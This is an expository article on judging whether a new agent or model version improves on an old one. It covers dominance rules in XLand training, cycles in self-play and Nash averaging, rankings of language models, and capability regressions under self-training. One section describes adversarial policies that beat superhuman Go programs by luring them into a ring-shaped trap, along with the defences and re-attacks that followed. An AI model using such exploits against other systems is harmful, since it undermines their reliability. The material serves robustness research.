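The cut at the median also disadvantages specialists. An agent that plays 45% of games perfectly and scores zero on the rest has zeros at all 51 percentiles. It therefore ranks below an agent that scores 0.1 on every game, even though its average score is 0.45. If it played 60% of games perfectly, its percentiles above the 40th would be higher than the other agent's, and the two would be incomparable.

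This reflects the preference for breadth, but it leaves some changes uncounted. An agent with a median score of 0.6 could fall from 1.0 to 0.7 on its best 40% of games and still count as improved after a tiny gain on its worst game. Raising its scores on those best games alone would not count as an improvement.

### How training used the rule

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Each generation was a population of agents learning in parallel with different settings, such as how fast they learnt and which tasks counted as too easy or too hard to train on.

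After an initial period, the system compared the agents every 100 million steps on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent dominated another, the system could replace the dominated agent with a copy of the better one and randomly change some of the copy's settings. If neither dominated the other, both continued.

This resembles the strict rule for accepting a successor, but it only controlled copying. Between comparisons, each agent learnt by raising a single number, its expected reward on its own training tasks. Nothing prevented this learning from lowering some percentiles.

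In practice, the system also simplified the rule by comparing only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. An agent could replace another only if none of its scores at these percentiles was lower and their sum was more than 1% higher. It could therefore replace an agent that did better at, say, the 30th percentile. If several pairs of agents qualified, the system chose the pair with the largest ratio between the two sums.

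In the first two generations, populations copied agents with higher participation instead of using dominance, because the initial goal was for agents to earn at least some reward in as many games as possible. After each generation, Stooke and colleagues also chose one agent for the next generation to imitate early in its training. For the first two generations they picked the agent with the highest participation, and after that the one with the highest 10th percentile. They could not have chosen by dominance alone if several agents were undominated.

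### A standard that moves

Stooke and colleagues added the best agent from each generation to the validation set. It became a new co-player and was also used to calculate the normaliser, the reward by which an agent's own reward is divided to give its score. If the new agent did better at a game than any earlier mixture of agents, the normaliser for that game rose and the other agents' scores fell.

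An agent's rank can therefore change even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose A and B play three games, and a new agent then raises the highest known reward in the first two from 100 to 500.

| Game | A's reward | B's reward | A's score before | B's score before | A's score after | B's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
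| 3 | 20 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With three games, the percentiles up to the median depend on the two lowest scores. Before the change, these were (0.20, 0.50) for A and (0.30, 0.50) for B, so B was better. Afterwards, they are (0.10, 0.18) for A and (0.10, 0.12) for B, so A is better. Game 1, where A scores higher, used to be above the median for both agents but now affects the comparison.

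This kind of reversal requires the cut at the median. If the rule used all percentiles and every score were positive, the dominating agent's scores would have a higher product than the other agent's. Changing a normaliser divides both products by the same amount, so the other agent could never become dominant, although the two could become incomparable. Rescaling does not affect task-by-task dominance, so A and B are incomparable by that standard both before and after the change.

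New co-players can change the ranking too, since the measure uses each agent's reward against the least favourable known opponents. Stooke and colleagues accept that "better" is relative to the agents known so far. They cite theoretical work suggesting that problems with several agents have no fixed objective, because finding better agents and improving the evaluation are the same problem. The standard changed only between generations, so it was the same for all agents within a population. Stooke and colleagues published results on a separate test set with seven fixed co-players, which makes the generations comparable.

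### Results over five generations

The test set had 11,746 tasks, one for each combination of 1,678 world-game pairs and the seven co-players. None of its games or worlds appeared in training.

| Test result | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median | 79% | 112% |

The first two generations earned reward for alternately achieving a goal and undoing it. This taught them to explore, which explains their high participation, but not to keep a goal satisfied. Later generations trained on the ordinary rewards, and their percentiles rose quickly. A median of 112% means that on half the tasks, the final agent earned at least 1.12 times the reference reward, which came from a fixed set of earlier agents.

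The final agent was therefore better on all three figures by a fixed standard. It earned some reward on all but about 5% of the test tasks, and those turned out to be impossible even for a person, mostly because they required control over an opponent's movements or grip.

Normalised scores tended to be higher on the more competitive games and on goals with many conditions. Stooke and colleagues interpret the scores as showing where the agent had improved most over the reference agents, which may have been weak at these games. The higher scores don't mean the agent found these games easier.

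They also designed 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent earned some reward in 36 of them, and its average reward was 585 out of a possible 900. In one task it failed, an opponent follows the agent, and the agent has to lead it to a particular floor. After 30 minutes of further training on that task alone, the agent could do it consistently.

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the training process to test their effect. Agents trained from scratch with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Without the exploration exercise and the adaptive choice of training tasks, agents learnt nothing meaningful. In a setup like that of the third generation, removing the adaptive choice of tasks lowered the 10th percentile by about 65%. The fifth generation also outperformed a fourth generation that had trained for the same additional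 time, so the gain did not come from longer training alone.

The paper's closest test of the dominance rule replaced population training with eight agents that had different settings and never copied each other. This lowered the best agent's 10th percentile score by about 20%. But it removed the copying and the changes to settings along with the rule, so losing any of them could have caused the drop. Testing the rule alone would require keeping the population training and selecting agents another way, for example by their average normalised score.

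There is some evidence that rising percentiles reflected better play in particular games. Stooke and colleagues tracked six of the hand-designed tasks at three points in the final generation's training and found that performance improved along with the percentiles. They also had 13 successive versions of the final agent play hide and seek against each other, and later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking. Still, the percentiles could have risen even if the agent got worse at some games. Ruling that out for the whole test set would require comparing the versions task by task.

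### What later work kept

DeepMind still used score percentiles to evaluate its next XLand agent, AdA, but mostly stopped using Pareto dominance to compare them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained AdA to improve over repeated attempts at an unfamiliar task. The team dropped population training and usually summarised performance by the 20th percentile alone. If that is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of tasks. A single percentile ranks any two agents unless they tie, and the team reports similar results for a range of percentiles.

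The normaliser also no longer changed. The team trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks and divided every agent's reward by the copy's best reward. An agent could still score above 1 by doing better than the copy.

A single percentile can hide large differences between tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, the median scores of both AdA and human players rose with repeated attempts. But people solved a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that required using an object to move another, and AdA solved some that people could not.

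The team did use dominance to compare how well agents adapt. It took each agent's median score after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts, and ranked one agent above another only if it was at least as good for every number of attempts and better for at least one. To choose the settings for its best agent, it then used Nash averaging to convert these comparisons into a single number for each agent. The team says that incomparable agents get the same number. That cannot always be true if an agent must also get a different number from any agent it dominates, for the same reason that the Beetle could not tie with both the BMW and the Lincoln.

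Other researchers have reported results using the whole distribution of scores. Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend performance profiles, curves that show how often an algorithm's scores exceed each threshold. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same recommendation for families of related tasks, such as controlling different traffic signals, and describes one method as stochastically dominating another if its curve is better throughout.

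*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) includes such profiles for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. It normalises each task by the best result among the methods compared, so adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores, as adding a stronger agent did in XLand. Unlike the XLand rule, these profiles only present results and don't decide which agents survive. If two curves cross, readers can see that neither method dominates and judge which part of the distribution matters more.

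## Self-play in games where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, and each new version trains to beat the one before it. Programs for chess and Go became stronger than any human this way. But suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the first version always plays rock. The second version learns to always play paper, and the third learns to always play scissors. The fourth always plays rock, so it is identical to the first, even though each version won every game against the one before it.

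Self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) make this assumption explicit in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. It holds if the game is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.

Cycles are a different problem from incomparability. Dominance leaves some pairs unranked but never gives conflicting rankings, whereas head-to-head results rank every pair that doesn't tie but can form a cycle. Treating each opponent as a task, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, shows how the two problems are connected.

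| Version | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Paper beats rock but does worse than rock against scissors, so neither dominates the other. The same is true in any cycle of three, because the loser of each match beats the third player and the winner loses to it.

If each version dominates the last over a fixed set of opponents, the versions can therefore never form a cycle. This test would be too strict if the set included every possible opponent, just as it was for universal intelligence when the set included every environment.

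### Splitting results into a rating and a cycle

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split a table of results into a part that a rating can capture and a part that it cannot. They start with the log-odds of each match, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and 4 means 98%.

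A program's rating r is its average log-odds against all the programs, counting 0 against itself. The log-odds of program i against program j are then

(rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ.

The difference in ratings is the transitive part, and the remainder c is the cyclic part. Suppose three programs, K, L and M, have the following results.

| Match | First program wins | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
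| K against L | 98% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| L against M | 98% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| M against K | 73% | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The ratings are 1 for K, 0 for L and −1 for M, although M usually beats K. With three programs, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds around the loop, which here is (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. With more programs, ratings reproduce all the results if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three add up to zero.

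A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, K would beat L and M, and L would beat M. The ratings would put the programs in the right order but give K an 88% chance against M, when the true figure would be 73%. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are typically transitive but not additive, as in this example.

Elo, the usual rating system in chess and Go, also predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If all the players meet equally often, the ratings settle at values where each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. If one player always plays rock, another paper and the third scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so equal ratings predict the right totals. Elo therefore rates all three equally and gives paper a 50% chance against rock, even though paper always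 wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example from Go, a cycle that earlier research had observed among the program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version had a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other had a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Prediction with a cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
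| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A developer who started with Zen and accepted any program that beat the current one could switch to the policy version, then to the value version, and then back to Zen. The last column comes from an extended Elo system that gives each program two more numbers to represent the cyclic part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same kind of decomposition into a statistical model.

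### Nash averaging

Average results, like win rates, depend on who takes part. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each win 99% of their games against the opponent they beat. All three have average log-odds of zero. If a second copy of scissors joins, rock's average rises to 1.15, because rock beats both copies, and paper's falls to −1.15.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this problem. It uses a game in which two managers each enter a program in a match without knowing the other's choice, and can choose at random with any probabilities they like. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a mixture of programs that no program beats on average. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each program's score is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

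In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture gives each program a probability of one third, and all three score zero. If a second copy of scissors joins, the two copies share one third between them and every score stays at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that this method is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, the voting method mentioned earlier, and an extension of it to other kinds of payoff.

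For K, L and M, the mixture is 4/9 K, 1/9 L and 4/9 M, and all three programs tie. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, K would beat both of the others and the mixture would be K alone. L would then score −2 and M −1, so M would rank above L even though L beats M 88% of the time, because only results against K would count. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly criticizes Nash averaging over tasks because it may judge agents on just a few tasks when data on many more are available.

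A small change in the results can also change the scores abruptly. As the cyclic part falls from just above 2 to just below it, L's score drops from 0 to about −3.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. One manager chose agents, and the other chose the games that were hardest for them. The human player tied with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had seemed better than people because the collection had too many games that suited programs. But they warned that the results depend on the quality of the data, and that users may have good reasons to disagree with the method's weights.

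### Measuring a population

When no single agent is best, one can measure a population of agents instead. In the 2019 paper, two populations compete as teams. Each team chooses the best mixture of its members, and the average result is their relative performance.

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors program keeps all its versions, and its opponent is a team with all three strategies. A team with only rock always loses, so it scores −1. A team with rock and paper does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest, which gives it −1/3. Once it adds scissors, it scores 0. The team improves at every step, although each new member is just the next strategy in the cycle. Adding a member can never make a team worse, since the team doesn't have to use the new member. In a transitive game, comparing teams is the same as comparing their best members.

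Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training methods on two games with many cycles. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, players divide coins among several areas and win each area where they have more coins than their opponent. Populations that trained against mixtures of their own members did much better than the final agent from self-play. But part of the difference came from discarding the earlier agents. When the researchers kept every version that self-play produced, that collection slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game.

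### Spinning tops

Self-play worked very well in chess and Go, even though cycles can hinder it. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is because cycles are common among mediocre players but rare among very strong ones. If height represents skill and width represents the extent of cycles, such a game is shaped like a spinning top. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

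Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in many games. In Go, two players can use their early moves to place stones in patterns that identify them, then play to win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. People are unlikely to play this way. Czarnecki and colleagues picture a game as a spinning top, with height for skill and width for the extent of cycles, and they place these strategies in its wide middle.

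To measure the width, they find a Nash equilibrium, set aside the strategies it uses as the first cluster, and repeat with the rest. Larger clusters indicate more cycles. They applied this to nine games, most of them small, with about 1,000 computer players per game. The players searched ahead to different depths, and some tried to lose. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill. Outside these nine, in Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

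The evidence has important limits. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so the players tested were a tiny sample of the possible ones. The Go results came from 3×3 and 4×4 boards instead of 19×19. The StarCraft II results came from AlphaStar, whose agents trained to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape partly reflects this training. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess results grouped by Elo rating, although grouping players can hide cycles between individuals.

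The clusters also give a condition under which winning guarantees progress. If a population contains a whole cluster and a new agent beats every member of the population, the new agent belongs to a higher cluster. The cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties with every strategy in its own cluster or a lower one, so at least one member of the cluster must tie with or beat each of those strategies.

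In simulations, small populations cycled, but populations above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategy. Nobody knows how large the clusters are in a real game like Go.

### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a cycle that includes players far above human level. They used about 14% of the computation needed to train KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, to train an adversary against a fixed copy of it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million steps per move.

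Yet human amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary wins against KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. People can learn this strategy too, and one of the researchers, an expert player, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

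This contradicts the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every player at a higher level beats every player at a lower one. It doesn't rule out a narrow top near perfect play, because KataGo may be much further from perfect than its results against people suggest. Also, none of the players that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled in small board games were trained to exploit a particular opponent.

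KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with the ring-shaped trap. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version at a low search setting. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version when that version used 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried stronger defences, alternating between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. However, a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps. The final KataGo was harder to exploit than the original when both versions searched more, so it had improved, but by much less than its record against known adversaries suggested.

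They also built a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness. Their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other affected programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

### Cycles in rankings of language models

Recent comparisons of language models show few outright cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo choose the better of two models' answers to each instruction. Its choices among three models were inconsistent for 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the models, and most often when the models were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the figure was 21% to 23%.

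Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all instructions and both orders of presentation left no cycles among 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model the others were compared with. Comparing every model with every other gave rankings closer to those from human votes.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) had language models play strategy games against each other for chips. In 41 of the 47 pairs that met, the higher-ranked model won more chips on average, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. The choice of measure mattered more than these exceptions, since a ranking by games won correlated at only 0.77 with the ranking by chips.

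A larger problem for comparing versions is that a single score can misstate the odds. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. For example, the scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their decisive votes.

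Bakshi and colleagues explain that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, whereas a choice between very different models depends more on taste. A new version's win over the old one therefore tends to exaggerate its gain against other models. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted the votes hardly any better, so these results look more like the transitive but non-additive case than like rock-paper-scissors.

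These rankings contain no cycles, but cycles might still appear if someone trained an opponent to exploit a particular model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that self-play can produce brittle skills and recommends testing agents against a population that can reveal cycles.

### When a win over the previous version is good evidence

Showing that a new version has improved first requires enough games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a computer card game, reports an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points after 1,000 games. A new version that wins 51% of them may be no better than the old one.

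The win must also be too large for the cyclic part to explain. If the cyclic part of any match in some group of programs is at most 0.5 in log-odds, then a version that wins more than 62% of games against its predecessor must have a higher rating in that group. In a purely transitive game, any reliable win is enough. Without a limit on the cyclic part, even a large margin is weak evidence of a higher rating, since the Go adversary beat KataGo 97% of the time.

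Matches against other opponents help to estimate that limit. If the new version beats the old one but loses more often to earlier versions or to players with different styles, the win may be one step in a cycle. If it does at least as well as the old version against all of them, the evidence of improvement is much stronger. Even then, a cycle may include an untested opponent, just as paper looks like a clear improvement on rock to someone who has never seen scissors.

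Developers can look for such opponents by training new ones against each version. A program's exploitability is how much more an opponent could gain against it than against perfect play. In small games, a computer can calculate this exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does. In larger games, training an adversary gives only a lower bound. In the card-game study, agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against opponents trained to exploit them.

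A program with low exploitability can still win less often against ordinary opponents than a more exploitable one. A program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, but it only breaks even on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while a program that always plays paper beats that opponent every game. A developer who cares about both exploitability and results against ordinary opponents should test the two versions against ordinary opponents and newly trained adversaries, giving the adversaries the same amount of training against each version.

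## Self-training that raises one ability and lowers another

A language model can also train on its own answers, without an opponent. It attempts a set of problems, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model may get better at those problems and worse at something else, which makes the new and old versions incomparable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) studies this kind of training in small coding models and proposes a rule for deciding which changes to accept.

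### Strategies that change the whole vector

Lin describes a training strategy by the change it makes to a model's capability vector c:

c → c + δ(c, x),

where x is the context in which the developer applies the strategy and δ lists the change in each ability. Because δ depends on c and x, a strategy that helps in one round can do harm in the next. In Lin's illustration, an agent gives a model 16 attempts at each problem instead of 4. Success at coding rises by 6 percentage points, but the variety of solutions falls by 4 and success on hard cases by 1. An agent that tracks only success at coding will use the strategy again.

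Lin calls this hidden regression. It occurs when a strategy raises the target ability but lowers some protected ability by more than a margin ε. The developer chooses the margin and the list of protected abilities, so a loss on anything outside the list goes unnoticed.

To prevent hidden regressions, Lin proposes a gate that picks the strategy with the largest expected gain on the target, subject to

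Pr(δⱼ < −ε) ≤ α for every protected ability j.

Suppose ε is 2 points and α is 5%. If a strategy's effect on translation is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1 point, the chance of losing more than 2 points is 2.3%, and the gate accepts the strategy. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the chance is 16%, and the gate rejects it. The gate can therefore reject a strategy just because its effect is uncertain, even if it does no harm on average.

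This rule is less strict than accepting only dominating successors, because it allows small losses. But no gain on the target can make up for a likely large loss on a protected ability.

### Collapse on the target itself

Lin trained two Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. A program earned a reward only if it passed all of a problem's tests. In one run of 200 training steps, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end.

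The ability that fell was the one the training rewarded, so this is not a trade-off between abilities. A single score is enough to detect the loss, and a developer would avoid it by keeping the version from step 50.

That run used only one random seed. Lin's main experiments used several seeds and chained ten rounds of 20 steps, with each round continuing from a version that the previous round produced. The table gives success at the end of the chain, averaged over three to five runs.

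| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Lin's gate | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO, a different training algorithm | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

Early stopping ends each round a few steps after the previous round's peak and carries the best version forward. GRPO rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. For the smaller model, the gate beat ordinary training in four of five paired runs, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the difference. For the larger model, the gate made no clear difference. Elsewhere, Lin reports a score of 25% for the untrained larger model, so none of these methods clearly improved it.

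Part of the rise and fall may be noise. According to an appendix, the score at each step is the share of 16 attempts that pass on a single randomly chosen problem. The success rates of 25% and 81% match 4 and 13 passes out of 16, so an easy problem at step 50 could explain some of the peak. Even if a model never changed, the highest of 20 independent scores would come before the last one 19 times in 20. This inflates the average drop of about 17 points that Lin reports for rounds with the larger model.

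Lin also restarted training from different points in the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, success was 81% when training restarted from step 50 and 0% when it restarted from step 150. Average success over those 20 steps was much closer, at 27% and 24%, so the final score of 0% may not mean permanent damage.

Tests after training are just as hard to interpret. Larger models that went through five rounds of ordinary training averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another, while an untrained model with 32 billion parameters averaged 37.7% and 34.2%. The trained models look far worse on the first set and better on the second.

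### What happened to the other abilities

Lin separately tested trained 7-billion-parameter models on C++ problems and on Python problems stated in languages other than English.

| Training | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, ordinary | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| Three rounds, early version of the gate | 32.1% | 24.3% |
| Five rounds, ordinary | 41.5% | 16.0% |
| Five rounds, with the gate | 26.8% | 15.2% |

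After three rounds, ordinary training had the higher average score in Python and training with the gate had the higher average in C++, though the C++ intervals overlap. The two methods are therefore incomparable on these averages. Every model scored about 0% on the non-English problems.

Lin presents these results as evidence of hidden regression. However, the study gives no C++ or non-English scores from before training, so it cannot show that either ability fell. A model that scores 0% after training may also have scored 0% before. The results do show that a high score in Python doesn't guarantee a high score in C++.

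One of the ten-round chains ended at 0.9% in Python but scored 22.3% in C++. Either the training had damaged something much narrower than the ability to program, or the final Python score was low by chance.

The experiments also barely test the vector version of the gate. In the main runs, the gate used one number, the ratio of final to peak success in Python. In three runs with the larger model, Lin tried a gate that also used C++ scores. Final success in Python was 15.1%, compared with 13.8% for the one-number gate, and the intervals overlap heavily. Lin doesn't report whether the added check kept C++ scores from falling, which was its purpose.

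### The earlier "self-improvement reversal"

Researchers had already noticed that self-training could make a model worse in ways the main score doesn't measure. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models on their own answers over several rounds. The best of three methods raised Mistral-7B's success rate on school-level arithmetic problems from 61.8% to 72.8%, but the model's answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. The researchers named this pattern self-improvement reversal.

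Wu and colleagues also gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each problem that only later versions had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice questions, since 64 guesses will nearly always include the right option. Less variety may leave people worse off if they generate many answers and check them, but people who ask each question once see only the higher success rate.

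After training the models on school arithmetic, the researchers also tested them on harder problems, in algebra, at five levels of difficulty. Two of the methods lowered overall success. The third raised it but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. The researchers interpret this as progress on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

A wider gap doesn't imply a loss of ability, however. The gap here is the difference between the success rates at levels 1 and 5, divided by the success rate at level 1. If success rises from 50% to 60% at level 1 and from 10% to 11% at level 5, the gap grows from 0.80 to 0.82, although the new version is better at both levels.

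### Forgetting and replay

Neural networks that learn a new task often get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss among the ways self-improvement can fail. A common remedy is replay, where developers mix examples of old tasks into the new training. If the original data are unavailable, a language model can generate the examples itself.

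Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested this on Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. The examples of the new task were supplied, so the model generated only the replay. In one experiment, the largest of their Qwen3 models trained on 256 examples from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers then replaced 59 of these examples with replay.

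| Training examples | Gain on MedQA | Worst change on four other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 256 medical | +1.17 points | −1.56 points |
| 197 medical, 59 stored from earlier tasks | +0.98 points | −0.88 points |
| 197 medical, 59 with self-generated answers | +0.49 points | −0.68 points |

Each step down the table reduces both the gain and the worst loss, so a developer has to decide how much medical knowledge to give up to avoid losing a point on another task. The differences are small, though. With 512 questions per task, 0.88 points is four or five questions, and each row averages only two runs.

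Averages can hide such losses. After the purely medical training, average accuracy on the other four tasks rose by 0.05 percentage points, but the model's answers changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of the questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%. Cho and colleagues therefore also report retention, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Retention of 100% would mean that the new version does at least as well as the old one on every question.

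Replay doesn't have to reduce the new gain if the replayed examples are added to the new ones rather than replacing them, though this requires more training. The same model gained almost 28 points on C-STANCE, a test of recognising a text's stance on a topic, with or without replay. Its average accuracy on four other tasks fell by 4.3 points without replay but rose by 1.1 points with self-generated replay, even though none of the four was among the replayed tasks.

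### When a trade-off is forced

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, investigated when a model must lose something in order to learn. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replay data.

In the most effective version of the method, the replay loss measures how far the model's predictions on old kinds of text have moved from the original model's predictions. A larger λ protects the original predictions more strongly. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learnt to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. The model kept all four abilities when it trained with self-generated replay, whereas without replay each new task erased the earlier abilities.

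The researchers then taught Spanish to two small models, one that had trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter and one that had trained on 17,000. With the penalty, the lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve in Spanish only by losing some of its English, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two languages. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters, and the heavily trained model had little of that capacity left.

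A model of fixed size can attain only some capability vectors. If none of them dominates its current vector, any gain in one ability requires a loss in another. Otherwise, a loss during training is due to the method, because a better method could have improved some abilities without lowering the others. A larger model can attain more vectors, so a loss that is unavoidable at one size may be avoidable at a larger one.

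A developer can check whether a loss was avoidable by repeating the training with replay or a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments at each step. If the loss disappears and the gain remains, the loss was avoidable. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments on C-STANCE, a learning rate of 0.0000001 gave a gain of 12.0 points and retention of 97% on other tasks, while a rate 30 times higher gave a gain of 9.7 points and retention of 82%. If the loss remains, a method the developer hasn't tried might still avoid it.

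The loss was also avoidable in a model that people use. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary training lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the penalty on self-generated text almost eliminated the loss. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain Lin's collapse either. If the success rate at step 50 was real, the model had enough parameters to perform much better than it did at step 200.

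### Gains that make later learning harder

A revision can also reduce a program's ability to learn, which ordinary benchmarks may not measure. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study programs that accept any change that immediately raises their utility. They use the term "utility–learning tension" for the conflict between this criterion and the conditions for learning from limited data.

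Their example is a program that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Raising the maximum degree from d to d + 1 keeps every earlier rule and adds new ones, so the best fit to the existing data can't get worse. But with more rules to choose from, the program needs more data to distinguish a good rule from one that fits by luck. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so the VC dimension here is d + 1.

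The theorem concerns the reachable family, which contains every rule in any family that the program could reach by following its own criterion for accepting changes. It states that the reachable family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite:

VC(reachable family) ≤ K for some finite K.

Learnable means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough regardless of the source of the data. That number grows roughly in proportion to K. If K is not finite, then for any number of examples the developer plans to collect, there is some source of data on which the learner will fail.

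The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source and that the validation data are independent of the training data. It also assumes that errors count as 0 or 1, that the program runs on an ordinary computer, and that only one aspect of the program changes at a time. It ignores running time. The limit on VC dimension must apply to the reachable family as a whole, because a family with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero, yet a program that could move through all such families could reach every possible rule.

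A further result shows how a program can destroy its own ability to learn. It assumes that some available change always raises the VC dimension without worsening the fit to current data, and that the utility includes a bonus for a higher VC dimension. Every such change then raises utility, so the program keeps accepting them and its VC dimension grows without limit. The bonus makes this result less surprising, because it rewards flexibility for its own sake. Wang and colleagues note that the VC dimension can also exceed any limit without the bonus if nothing stops it, but they don't prove that it will.

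A model may still be able to learn after it loses the guarantee. The theorem covers the worst possible source of data, and the researchers acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case results suggest. The theorem is also in tension with the capacity study, because adding parameters can give a model room to learn without forgetting but can also raise the VC dimension, and with it the number of examples the guarantee requires.

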